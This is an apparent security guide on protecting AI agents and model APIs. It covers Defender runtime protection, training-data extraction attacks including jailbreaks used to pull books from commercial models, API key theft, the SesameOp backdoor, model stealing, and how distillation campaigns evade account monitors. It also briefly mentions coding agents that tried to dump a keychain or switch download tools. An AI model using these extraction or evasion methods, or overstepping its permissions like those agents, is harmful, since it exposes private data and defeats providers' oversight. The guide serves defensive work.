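Runtime protection is off by default, according to *Securing AI Agents With Runtime Protection Using Microsoft Defender And Intune* (Nair, 2026). An administrator can turn it on in block mode or audit mode. In block mode, Defender stops the action, tells the user in the agent's window and in a Windows notification, and sends the security team an alert graded from low to critical. In audit mode, it raises an alert but lets the action continue.

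Microsoft recommends starting in audit mode on a few devices where people actively use agents, reviewing the alerts for one to two weeks and reporting false positives. The customer then extends audit mode to more devices, and switches groups of them to block mode once the alerts have proved accurate. This is sensible, because a tool that keeps interrupting developers without reason will soon lose support inside the company. But Defender grades every alert in audit mode as informational, and one of them could indicate an attack that has just succeeded, so somebody has to read them promptly even during a trial.

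For a few of the agents that have no hooks, Defender offers network inspection, which scans the traffic between the agent and the model's provider for prompt injection. According to jeffreyappel.nl, another practitioner's guide, this inspection doesn't support agents that use HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's transfer protocol, or certificate pinning. An agent with certificate pinning accepts only particular certificates from the server, so it refuses the connection if inspection software intercepts it.

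The lists of supported agents are short. In June, *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint* (Miller, 2026) called the range "narrow but important", when hooks worked only with Claude Code and Copilot CLI. By late November, the list on jeffreyappel.nl had grown to include the GitHub Copilot app, the code mode of Claude Desktop, and the Copilot and Claude Code extensions for VS Code. Network inspection covered OpenClaw, Ollama Desktop, ChatGPT Classic and the chat mode of ChatGPT Desktop. Neither list included Cursor or Codex, the agents that tried to dump the keychain in Elastic's case and switched download tools in Sophos's. Shteinberg had described Codex support as "coming soon" in June.

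Digital Matters' *Defender AI Agent Discovery* (2026) reports that Microsoft's post for its Ignite conference on 17 November described runtime protection as generally available, but Microsoft's documentation still called it a preview on 20 November. The feature requires Defender for Endpoint Plan 2 or a larger Microsoft package that includes it. During the preview, devices also had to receive test versions of Defender's updates, which the guide on jeffreyappel.nl advises against using on more than a couple of test machines. An administrator should check which version and update channel the feature now needs, then run Microsoft's demonstration on a real laptop, because one reader of that guide had switched everything on and found that the test prompt raised no alert.

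Runtime protection also works only on Windows, so it couldn't have recorded the prompt on Elastic's Mac. *AI agents can now face an explicit security verdict before acting* (Udinmwen, October 2026) describes AI Guardian, a free Mac tool from Bitdefender that gives a verdict on an agent's action before it runs.

Defender can list far more agents than it can inspect. Its inventory of agents on employees' computers has been generally available since late October and covers Windows and macOS. Together with a Microsoft network service, it now recognises more than 60 agents and shows which device and user each one belongs to. The example company can use the inventory to find developers whose agents have no hook or network inspection, then either move them to a supported agent or keep the endpoint rules strict on their machines.

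## Keep a model from giving up its training data

Suppose the example company wants its support assistant to write more like its most experienced staff, so it fine-tunes a model on three years of old support emails. Fine-tuning means continuing an existing model's training on a smaller set of text. Some months later, a stranger asks about a delivery to Mill Lane and gets a reply containing another customer's name and house number. The model had learned these details in training and produced them without any hidden instruction in the stranger's email or a search of the customer database.

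An address can get into a model's reply by two routes, which need different remedies. In the first, the application may have put a database result or retrieved document containing the address in the prompt. Ordinary software fetched that data, so it can also check whether the user has a right to see it, and can screen the reply. Once the company deletes the record, later searches won't find it.

The address may instead be in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The model doesn't look the address up, so there is no step where the company can check a user's permission, and every user gets answers from the same weights. The company also can't find the address in the weights and delete it like a row in a database. The reliable way to remove it is to retrain the model without it.

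### How a model memorises text

During training, software shows the model a passage and adjusts the weights to make each token that came next a little more probable. It tries to minimise the loss −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), where p is the probability the model gave to token xᵢ after seeing the tokens before it. The model mostly learns general patterns this way, but it sometimes gives a particular passage a far higher probability than general knowledge of the language would explain, and researchers call this memorisation.

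The difference is enormous over a long passage because the probabilities multiply. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 30 percent, its chance of producing 50 correct tokens in a row is about 1 in 10²⁶. At 90 percent per token, the chance is about 1 in 200.

Repeated text is more at risk because each repeat raises the probability of the same tokens. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) tested this on OpenAI's GPT-2 in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. One web page in the model's training data listed links to Reddit discussions, some of them dozens of times. The researchers gave the model the opening that all the links shared and generated 10,000 continuations. The largest version reproduced every link they checked that appeared at least 33 times, and none that appeared 17 times or fewer. The smallest version reproduced none. Later research, summarised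 in *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026), found that repetition, model size and prompt length all have a significant effect.

### Generate first, then test

An attacker who wants training data usually doesn't know what is in it, so the basic attack is to generate a large number of outputs and work out which the model has memorised.

Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2 and looked for ones copied from its training data. They compared the probability GPT-2 gave each sample with another measure of predictability, such as how far a file-compression program could shrink it. If GPT-2 gives a high probability to a string of random digits that hardly shrinks, the string most likely came from the training data. A page that repeats one phrase is weak evidence of this, because its repetition makes it both probable and easy to shrink.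 The researchers chose 1,800 candidates and, with OpenAI's help, confirmed that 604 were verbatim training text. Sixteen of those contained the contact details of private individuals.

A third of the candidates were genuine, but that is only the sorting's success rate. The confirmed cases make up just 0.1 percent of all 600,000 samples, though the true share must be higher because the researchers checked so few.

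*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that ChatGPT could leak its training data, although chat models had at first seemed much safer. With the older method, only 0.02 percent of the tokens ChatGPT produced belonged to passages copied from known web text. A prompt that made the model abandon its chat style caused it to emit training data about 150 times as often. For $200, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages. Because they had no access to OpenAI's training set, they counted a passage only if at least 50 tokens matched a nine-terabyte collection of web text word for word. Memorised personal information appeared in 16.9 percent of the outputs they checked for it.

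The researchers reported the flaw to OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing it. What the attack showed about testing now matters more than the specific prompt. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the openings of passages they knew it had memorised, it completed only 3.5 percent of the passages. A sibling model with less chat training completed 75 percent. Chat training had hidden the text without removing it, so an ordinary audit of the chat model would have missed the memorised text.

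### Books from open and commercial models

Averages can also hide wide variation. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download on 200 books. They slid a window through each book, gave the model 50 tokens at each position and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted any probability above 0.1 percent as extraction.

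Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 percent of passages sampled at random from the book collection, but nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. For 43 percent of the Harry Potter text, the model had at least a one-in-two chance of reproducing a given passage, so an attacker would need about two tries per passage. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, the memorised share was below 0.4 percent at every threshold the researchers list. As a check, they ran the same procedure on books published after the Llama models were trained, and only copyright notices and popular quotations came near the threshold.

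Commercial models have refusals and output filters as well. Between August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four of them the opening words of a book and then repeatedly asked for more. They had to jailbreak two of the models before these would start. To avoid counting coincidences, they scored only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. These are their results for the first Harry Potter novel:

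| Model | Jailbreak used | Share of book recovered | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 480 | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 31 | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 52 | $8.16 |

The settings differed between models, so the table doesn't rank them. Most of the other attempts to extract copyrighted books recovered 10 percent or less. The attempt on a novel from July 2025, which was too new for any of the models to have trained on, recovered nothing. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. When the disclosure period ended in December 2025, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

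Famous novels are close to a worst case for memorisation because the web is full of copies and quotations of them, which isn't true of a customer's email. But text doesn't have to be famous for a model to memorise it. GPT-2 memorised an 87-character random string that appeared in only one document, where it occurred ten times.

Models copy much less of their training data when users aren't trying to extract it. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, checked the outputs of three open models against their complete training data. When the prompts were ordinary sentences, at most 0.03 percent of outputs were copies of 50 tokens or more, compared with 0.14 to 0.52 percent when the models were attacked with the openings of training documents. With no prompt, the models often copied as much as they did under attack, but most of the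 copied text was software licences, code and templates.

*Mimir* (2026) reports an audit of a small model that found copied spans of at least 50 tokens in 0.00022 to 0.015 percent of training documents. If the higher rate applied to 300,000 support emails, 45 of them would be at risk. That is a small share, but the company would still have to explain any leak to the customers affected. None of these experiments shows how much training data the newest commercial models reveal, and the ChatGPT case is a reason not to assume that a model that behaves well in normal use will keep its training data private.

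### Why the usual tools see nothing

The reply about Mill Lane passes through the firewall and the mail server like any other reply. The assistant didn't look up an order, so the database has no query to log, and the check that the person asking owns the order never runs. EDR can flag a program that opens a file of customer records, but here no program opens one. If the model runs at an outside provider, the company's EDR isn't installed on the computer that runs it.

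DLP patterns can catch a card number but not an ordinary name and address like those in the earlier email attack. DLP can also catch text that matches a fingerprint, a compact code computed from a document the company has registered as sensitive. Fingerprints help only if somebody registered the old emails and the reply copies enough of one to match.

### Clean the data before training

Text left out of training can't leak from a model's weights, so the first control is to remove duplicates and sensitive records before training. The benefit of removing duplicates depends heavily on how finely the software looks for them. Nasr and colleagues compared versions of the open Pythia models trained with and without deduplication, and estimated that it reduced the amount of extractable text by about 5 percent in a smaller model and almost not at all in a larger one. They attribute this to the coarseness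 of the method, since software that removes only duplicate documents leaves in place all ten copies of a line repeated within one document.

Email is particularly prone to this because most mail programs quote the earlier messages below each reply. After ten exchanges about a lost parcel, the customer's first message, with the address in it, may appear in the archive ten times. No two emails are identical, so a search for duplicate documents would find none. The company should strip quoted text and signatures first, then look for repeated passages.

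The company should also replace names, addresses and order numbers with placeholders. The model can learn a polite way to explain a delay without learning whose parcel was late. Carlini and colleagues warn that automatic tools will miss some details, so cleaning reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. The company might not need to fine-tune on emails at all, because a short style guide in the system prompt could achieve much of the same result without any customer data.

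### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the one control here that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. A training procedure M, which involves some randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every pair of training sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and every set S of possible results. A small ε means that the model would have come out much the same without that record. The other number, δ, is a tiny allowance for failure.

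Suppose a model trained without one customer's email would by chance produce her address in one reply out of a million. With ε = 1, adding the email to the training data can raise that rate to at most about 2.7 in a million, plus δ. The guarantee holds no matter how the attacker words the question.

The usual way to do this is to cap how far each record can move the weights in a training step, then add random noise. The noise hides rare secrets, but also rare facts that the company wanted the model to learn. Carlini and colleagues note that such training takes longer and usually makes the model less accurate, especially on unusual material. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues wrote in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) that this was why no leading large language model was trained this way. The loss of accuracy depends on ε and the amount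 of data, so there's no general figure. To measure it, the company would have to fine-tune once with the noise and once without, then compare the answers on emails it had kept out of training.

It also has to decide what counts as a record. If each email is a record and one customer wrote ten, all with the same address, the factor for her is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the guarantee is nearly worthless. All of a customer's emails together should be one record. Emails in a support archive can be grouped this way because every message has a sender, but grouping is very hard with text from the open web, where nobody knows which pages mention the same person.

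### Match replies against protected text

The remaining controls work after training, when the model may already have memorised some of its training data. One is to index protected text and block any reply that overlaps with it. The filter splits the protected text into overlapping sequences of a fixed number of words. For example, the line "Please leave the parcel with Mrs Okafor at 14 Mill Lane" in an old email contains seven five-word sequences, from "Please leave the parcel with" to "Okafor at 14 Mill Lane". The filter splits each draft reply in the same way and checks for matching sequences.

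| Draft reply | Longest run shared with the email | Five-word filter | Four-word filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| You asked us to leave the parcel with Mrs Okafor at 14 Mill Lane. | 10 words | Blocks | Blocks |
| The parcel goes to Mrs Okafor, who lives at 14 Mill Lane. | 4 words | Passes | Blocks |
| Our driver will leave the parcel with a neighbour. | 4 words | Passes | Blocks |

The second reply reveals as much as the first, but the five-word filter lets it through. The four-word filter blocks it, but also blocks the harmless third reply, which the assistant might need to send fifty times a day. Changing the length reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

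Ippolito and colleagues showed that this is a weakness of the whole approach. They built a filter that checks each token as the model generates it. If the token would complete a sequence from the indexed training data, the filter makes the model choose a different one, so no indexed sequence can appear in full. The models still reproduced training text with small changes, such as synonyms or different punctuation, that a person would have considered almost identical to the original. When the researchers counted close copies as well as exact ones in unfiltered output, they found up to twice as much memorised text.

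GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had a filter of this kind, which blocked suggestions that shared about 150 characters with public code. It stopped a well-known function in its original form but let the same function through when the prompt called for a different style. This can happen without an attacker, because programmers change styles for ordinary reasons. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports from earlier research that comparing the meaning of texts can find leaks that comparing strings misses. However, a filter on meaning would presumably also flag more innocent replies.

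An exact filter is still worth having, since it stops the most blatant copies and needs few resources for a small archive. Ippolito and colleagues fitted all the ten-token sequences from 800 gigabytes of text into an index of 40.5 gigabytes. Keeping only the sequences that occurred more than once cut it to 1.6 gigabytes. The company shouldn't leave out sequences that occur only once, because an address that appears once is still private. Indexing a model's full training data takes far more resources. The largest index that Barmina and colleagues built required 52 terabytes of storage and some 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time.

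### Limit bulk querying

The basic attack generates thousands of outputs and needs a request for each, so a cap on requests makes it slower and more expensive. How much the cap helps depends on how strongly the model has memorised the text. If a passage comes out once in 1,000 tries, an attacker limited to 20 emails a day needs about 50 days. If it comes out every second time, the attacker needs two emails, and no limit that customers would tolerate can prevent that.

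Capping the amount of text a user can extract in one conversation would have cut short the book extractions, some of which ran to hundreds of requests without a refusal. A cap would not stop a model from leaking something as short as a single address. An attacker can get around the cap by spreading requests over many accounts, which is also a problem when someone queries a model in bulk to copy its abilities.

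### What a company can do with a rented model

Only a model's provider can inspect its original training data, remove duplicates from it or index it. A company that rents the model can at most ask what the provider has done and what its tests found. The company does control the data it uses for fine-tuning, which is also where the model would get details about the company's own customers.

Fine-tuning can also expose the provider's training data. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuned commercial models reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of books that weren't in the fine-tuning data. Cooper (2026) persuasively rejects that figure in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. The figure counts matches of only five words, when the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words, and the prompts contained detailed summaries of the passages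 the models were supposed to recall. But Cooper accepts that fine-tuning can reveal text from earlier training, and that the longest passages in the study, one of them around 460 words, are real extraction. A company that fine-tunes a rented model should therefore test whether it leaks the provider's training data as well as the company's own emails.

Short matches would also mislead the company in its own tests. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) had an open model continue Wikipedia passages and checked whether the next ten tokens were exactly right. They were right for 7.5 percent of passages from the model's training data, but also for 1.8 percent of passages it had never seen, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was only predictable text.

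They propose scoring unseen text in the same way and using those scores to set the threshold. The company could take 999 emails that arrived after it had assembled its training set, clean them the same way, and measure the probability the fine-tuned model assigns to a 50-token stretch of each, given the text before it. For a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the threshold is the tenth-highest of those 999 scores. If a training email scores higher, the model has probably memorised it. If the company checks 10,000 training emails, it should expect about 100 to exceed the threshold by chance, so it has to check whether clearly more than 100 do and read the highest scorers.

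This test needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial APIs don't provide. Without them, the company can only generate many continuations and count how often the real text appears, which finds less memorized text. An email with a low score might still leak in response to another prompt. If the test finds customers' details, the company should remove those emails from the training set and fine-tune again from the original model, since an output filter would leave the details in the weights.

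## Detect misuse of model APIs behind valid credentials

To detect misuse behind valid credentials, a model provider has to compare each request with the key owner's usual activity and with what other accounts are sending at the same time. For example, a request to analyse a table of sales figures is misuse if the sender stole the key, or if it is one of 20,000 similar requests whose answers will train a competing model. The request alone doesn't reveal either problem, because the key is valid, the account holder has paid every bill, and thousands of honest customers ask for the same thing every day.

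The customer's network tools do little to detect this misuse. The example company's firewall has to allow connections to the provider because the support assistant depends on them. A thief who uses the company's key from an outside computer sends no traffic through the company's network.

### Stolen keys

A program sends an API key with each request, and the provider bills the key's owner. Security companies call the theft of access to AI models "LLMjacking". Sysdig, a cloud security vendor, dates the first documented cases to mid-2024. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes fraudulent bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. *LLMjacking* (2026), by the security engineer Marc David, reports from Google's findings that some victims' charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day, and some reached $1 million before the access ended. Thieves also resell access.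 A service called Jet Night offers unlimited use for about $60 a month, and Google believes it runs on stolen keys.

Many keys are easy to find. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected affiliate of the ShinyHunters criminal group who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. Suspected members of the group also stole AI keys from companies' software vendors and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Attackers can also get access to models through a cloud account, without a model key. Red Sky Alliance recounts a case in which a leaked Amazon cloud credential let thieves use the paid models there.

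A key that expired after an hour would have been much less useful to the thief who had three weeks, though short-lived keys don't help if the thief still controls the system that issues new ones. Where the provider allows it, the company can also limit each key to one purpose, so that the support assistant's key works only with the assistant's model and from the company's servers. This prevents someone from using a copied key on another computer, but it doesn't stop an attacker who has taken over the server.

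A spending cap limits the loss, and a daily cap limits it more than a monthly one. If the assistant normally costs $400 a day and the company sets a monthly cap of $15,000, a thief could spend nearly all of it on the first afternoon of the month. A daily cap of $600 prevents that. But the assistant stops answering customers once the thief has used up the day's allowance, so the company needs an alert well below the cap and separate keys for its coding agents. It should also check that the cap stops requests, because some budget settings only send a warning.

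Rate limits need to cover tokens as well as requests, because providers charge by the token. Sixty requests a minute use 30,000 tokens if each request contains 500, but 12 million if each contains 200,000.

None of these limits catches a thief whose daily use is small. To catch one, the company can compare its own log with the provider's usage record. If the assistant answers 100,000 emails a day and runs the model twice for each, the application should log about 200,000 requests, plus any retries. If it logged 200,000 and the provider billed the key for 210,000, something else probably made the other 10,000. The provider can't do this check because it doesn't know how many emails the company received.

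### SesameOp: orders through a model provider

Malware inside a company's network can also use a model API with the attacker's key. In July 2025, Microsoft's incident responders found a backdoor (a program that gives an intruder remote control of a computer) in a network where intruders had been present for several months. They named it SesameOp. It connected to OpenAI, whereas a typical backdoor connects to a server that the attacker runs, which a firewall can block once somebody has identified it.

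The malware used the Assistants API, a service for building custom AI assistants that also stored messages. It signed in with a key in its configuration and fetched the account's list of assistants, which the attacker had created to pass instructions. The description "SLEEP" meant that the malware should wait, and "Payload" meant that a stored message contained a command. The malware fetched the message, decrypted it and ran the command on the infected computer. It then posted the encrypted output as another message and created an assistant marked "Result" for the attacker to find.

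The attack didn't use a language model. OpenAI's review found that the account had made a limited number of API calls and hadn't otherwise used its models or services. A detector that scores prompts would therefore have found no attack, and the commands would still have been encrypted after a proxy decrypted the connection. The malware used the service's ordinary features, so there was no flaw to patch. OpenAI disabled the key and the account. It planned to retire the Assistants API in August 2026, but an attacker could do much the same with other services that store text.

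Endpoint software had a better chance of catching SesameOp, which ran inside a legitimate program that the attacker had made load a malicious library. Microsoft Defender has an alert for that technique. Microsoft also published a search that lists the programs connecting to OpenAI's API, with the number of devices and days for each. If the example company used OpenAI, it would expect the list to include the support application and some coding agents. A Visual Studio utility that connects every day from a file server would need investigation.

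The search works less well on developers' laptops, where new programs with a good reason to contact a model provider appear all the time. An egress control can block the provider's address on every machine that doesn't need it. The company can send model traffic from the other machines through a gateway that attaches the company's own key, so an attacker's key never reaches the provider.

### Recovering part of a model from its scores

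A provider can counter some API misuse by removing the feature that the attack needs. In an older example, described in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of commercial models from ordinary API responses.

That layer multiplies a list of h internal numbers, x, by a fixed matrix W to produce a list of scores, z = Wx, with one score for each token in the vocabulary. OpenAI's small Ada model had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, but h was only 1,024. No matter how varied the prompts were, at most 1,024 of the resulting score lists could be linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. The researchers found h by collecting more than 1,024 lists and counting the independent ones. They also recovered W from the lists, up to an unknown transformation of the internal numbers.

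The APIs returned probabilities only for the few most likely tokens, but they also let callers raise the score of any token. The researchers could therefore push one token after another into the returned group and see its probability. Recovering the whole matrix cost less than $20 for Ada and a related model, Babbage, and the researchers estimated that it would cost less than $2,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The matrix was only one layer, far from a working copy of the model. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response, including by restricting how callers could combine score adjustments with returned probabilities.

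Few customers needed that combination, so the fix disrupted little legitimate use. Distillation is harder to prevent because it uses the model's answers, which customers pay for.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude without permission. It reported over 16 million prompt-and-answer exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Lawfare, OpenAI and Google reported similar attacks that month, and Google's example involved 100,000 queries to Gemini.

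The average is about 670 exchanges per account, which a developer with a coding agent could easily produce. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories used proxy services that resell access through large pools of accounts. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, another took its place.

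Anthropic used several kinds of evidence to connect the accounts. One typical prompt, harmless in itself, told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights with complete reasoning. Variations on it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all targeting the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent traffic in sync. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours.

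Such patterns can show that accounts belong together, but not who controls them. To determine that, Anthropic relied on network addresses, technical indicators and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Outsiders can't check most of this, and Anthropic competes with the companies it named.

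In September, Anthropic reported larger campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since its first disclosure. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 each. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Anthropic also reported that Moonshot had secretly passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude, returned the answers as its own model's, and saved at least some of them for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, fewer than six per account per day. The prompts were worded like ordinary requests because real users had written them.

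In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) formally accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024. The US agencies said that the Chinese government was likely aware of this and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy.

The advisory includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models it says DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those two came out in August and September 2025. Its general accusation agrees with Anthropic's, though the agencies may have relied partly on the same evidence.

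China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusation was groundless. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a common practice and a neutral technique that US companies also use, including on Chinese models. Xinhua's *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026) reports that the ministry also objected to broad regional restrictions in some US companies' terms.

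The ministry is right that distillation is legitimate in general, and both Anthropic and the US agencies accept this. They object to taking answers without permission, by means that Anthropic says included false identities and stolen payment cards. The ministry doesn't address those methods in its reply. Its comparison with companies using openly available Chinese models is also weak, because the owners of those models gave permission. A provider's detection system therefore needs to establish who controls the accounts and whether the terms allow what they are doing, rather than whether somebody is distilling in the abstract.

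### Fifty accounts, each under its limit

Suppose a provider has 100,000 active accounts and limits each to 1,000 requests and 2 million tokens a day. A laboratory uses 50 of these accounts to collect worked answers to statistics problems. The invented figures below show how the same traffic looks at two levels.

| Daily measure | One of the laboratory's accounts | All 50 together | 50 ordinary accounts |
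|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 400 | 20,000 | 6,000 |
| Tokens | 1.2 million | 60 million | 15 million |
| Payment cards | 1 | 4 | 49 |
| Most accounts pausing in the same ten minutes | Not applicable | 47 | 6 |
| Requests about statistics problems | 95% | 95% | 1% |

No single account exceeds a limit, and one that asks almost entirely about statistics could well belong to a student. But 50 accounts that share four payment cards and start and stop together are very unlikely to belong to 50 independent customers.

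Each clue alone has innocent explanations. An employer may pay for a dozen accounts with one card, a homework deadline may send a whole class to the same topic, and an outage makes everybody pause. The provider could link two accounts only when at least two clues agree. Timing and subject would still link accounts that use different cards, so all but a few of the 50 would fall into one group. The provider can then limit the group as a whole, ask its members for identification and watch for new accounts that join it.

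A careful attacker would use separate cards and vary the timing. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested how much a provider could still learn from the prompts alone. He planted 50 accounts among real chat users and gave each the volume of a typical user, about 33 prompts a week. Methods that judged accounts one at a time caught the campaign in at most 1 percent of weeks. A monitor that looked for groups of accounts with jointly unusual topics caught campaigns built from narrow sets of problems 86 to 100 percent of the time, with about 2 percent false alarms. These results came from 17 later weeks that were not used to design the monitor.

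The poor result for single accounts is unsurprising. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) explains that two well-known earlier detectors assume one account contains the whole extraction.

Khilar's monitor had serious limits too. In development tests, it caught a campaign with a broad mix of topics in only 1 percent of weeks. Honest customers who ran a standard maths benchmark from three or ten accounts triggered it in about 80 percent of weeks, because it detects coordination but not what the answers are used for. The planted accounts also made up at least 14 percent of each group tested. At shares of 2.5 percent or below, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns while keeping false alarms low. The 50 accounts in the table are 0.05 percent of the provider's total.

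Prompt similarity therefore works best after payment or network data has narrowed the search. When Khilar started with 30 percent of a campaign's accounts known, his method found 96 to 100 percent of the campaign's accounts in total, although he set its thresholds using knowledge that a real provider would lack. In his tests, campaigns that escaped every detector improved a small model at most 42 percent as much as an undisguised campaign did.

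### Making stolen answers less useful

Identity checks make it harder to open new accounts. Anthropic can require account holders to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. But checking the identity behind a stolen key identifies the key's legitimate owner, not the thief, and a company can pass a check while hiding who controls it. Anthropic reports that MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company that had no obvious link to MiniMax. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of that organisation's accounts at once.

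The provider can also change what it returns. Distillers particularly want the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and Claude now returns only a summary of it. According to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a model trained on full reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on a programming benchmark, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8 percent. The summaries were worse training material, but a distiller might still find them useful.

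Anthropic added a classifier to block attempts to extract the full reasoning, set lower limits for accounts that keep trying, and restricted editing of earlier parts of a conversation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that distillers now harvest 90 to 99 percent less data. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the drop was in the number of reasoning tokens. Anyone with an account can still get ordinary answers, and Anthropic can't count distillers it hasn't detected.

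许 reports that the classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.1 percent. At that rate, a provider with 100 million requests a day could still block up to 100,000 harmless ones, and Anthropic has charged for blocked requests since 24 September. Anthropic has also turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic, so a provider short of revenue has a reason to look less closely for misuse.

NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers. This seems riskier than blocking them, because an honest customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it. The agencies also want model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare records, since distillers can switch between them. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* describes central routing systems that manage requests across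 providers and automatically strip identifying metadata from each request.

A provider can also mark its model's answers so that it can detect whether another model was trained on them. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) tested this by rewriting a model's reasoning. With 20 test questions, the method identified at least 99 percent of the models trained on marked text and wrongly flagged at most 2 percent of the others. With only five questions, detection fell to 55 percent for one of the three student models. The mark gives the provider evidence for a dispute, but only after a competitor has trained its model.

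### What the customer has to watch

The example company can't see the other 49 accounts in a campaign, so it isn't responsible for finding them, but it is responsible for its own keys. It may be the only party able to recognise that a request made under its name isn't its own. If it finds such a request, it should revoke the key and send the provider the times and amounts of the unexplained use. It should act quickly, both to limit the bill and because proxy services use stolen keys to supply distillers. A provider that notices the campaign may block the key, which would also stop the company's support assistant.

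Conversely, outgoing traffic can reveal that staff are using somebody else's stolen access. A developer who buys a cheap unlimited plan from a reseller sends the company's source code through a stranger's server. Anthropic found that proxy operators often save these conversations without the users' knowledge, and that laboratories buy them as training data. The company should block AI resellers it hasn't approved and give developers enough legitimate access that they aren't tempted to use one.

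The company also has to monitor its own users. Someone could use the support assistant as a free chatbot or collect its answers in bulk, and the provider would see only more traffic on the company's key. Only the company knows which email address sent each request, so it has to limit messages and tokens for each sender and look for groups of senders that behave alike.

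## Choose where the AI security layer sits

An AI security layer can block only what passes through it, so its position limits which attacks it can stop. The example company could put controls at any of five points between a customer and the model. Suppose customers can now reach its support assistant through a chat window on its website as well as by email.

### What passes through each position

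A reverse proxy receives requests from the internet on a website's behalf and forwards them to the application. It can read what a visitor types into the chat window, along with the visitor's network address, and can block the message. Some reverse proxies also check the reply on its way back. But like the WAF, a reverse proxy never receives customers' emails. It also can't check the documents the application retrieves or the tools it runs, because those steps happen after the proxy has forwarded the request. *Cloudflare*, NeuralTrust's guide to running its detectors on Cloudflare's network, lists model replies, tool calls and tool results among the data they don't receive there.

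A gateway sits between the company's applications and the models they use. It reads the finished prompt, including retrieved documents and the results of earlier tool calls. It also reads the model's reply, including any tool call, and can block or change either. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway at PayPal, which serves more than 12,000 developers and handles roughly 200 billion tokens a day. Developers and applications sign in with an internal credential and the gateway supplies the model provider's key, so a leaked configuration file doesn't contain that key. For applications that handle sensitive data, the gateway can replace personal details with realistic substitutes before the prompt leaves PayPal, then restore the originals in the reply.

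A gateway misses requests that bypass it, such as those a developer sends with her own API key, unless the firewall blocks direct connections to providers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a gateway can't enforce rules on a model's reasoning, on what an agent reads from its memory, or on what code does inside a sandbox.

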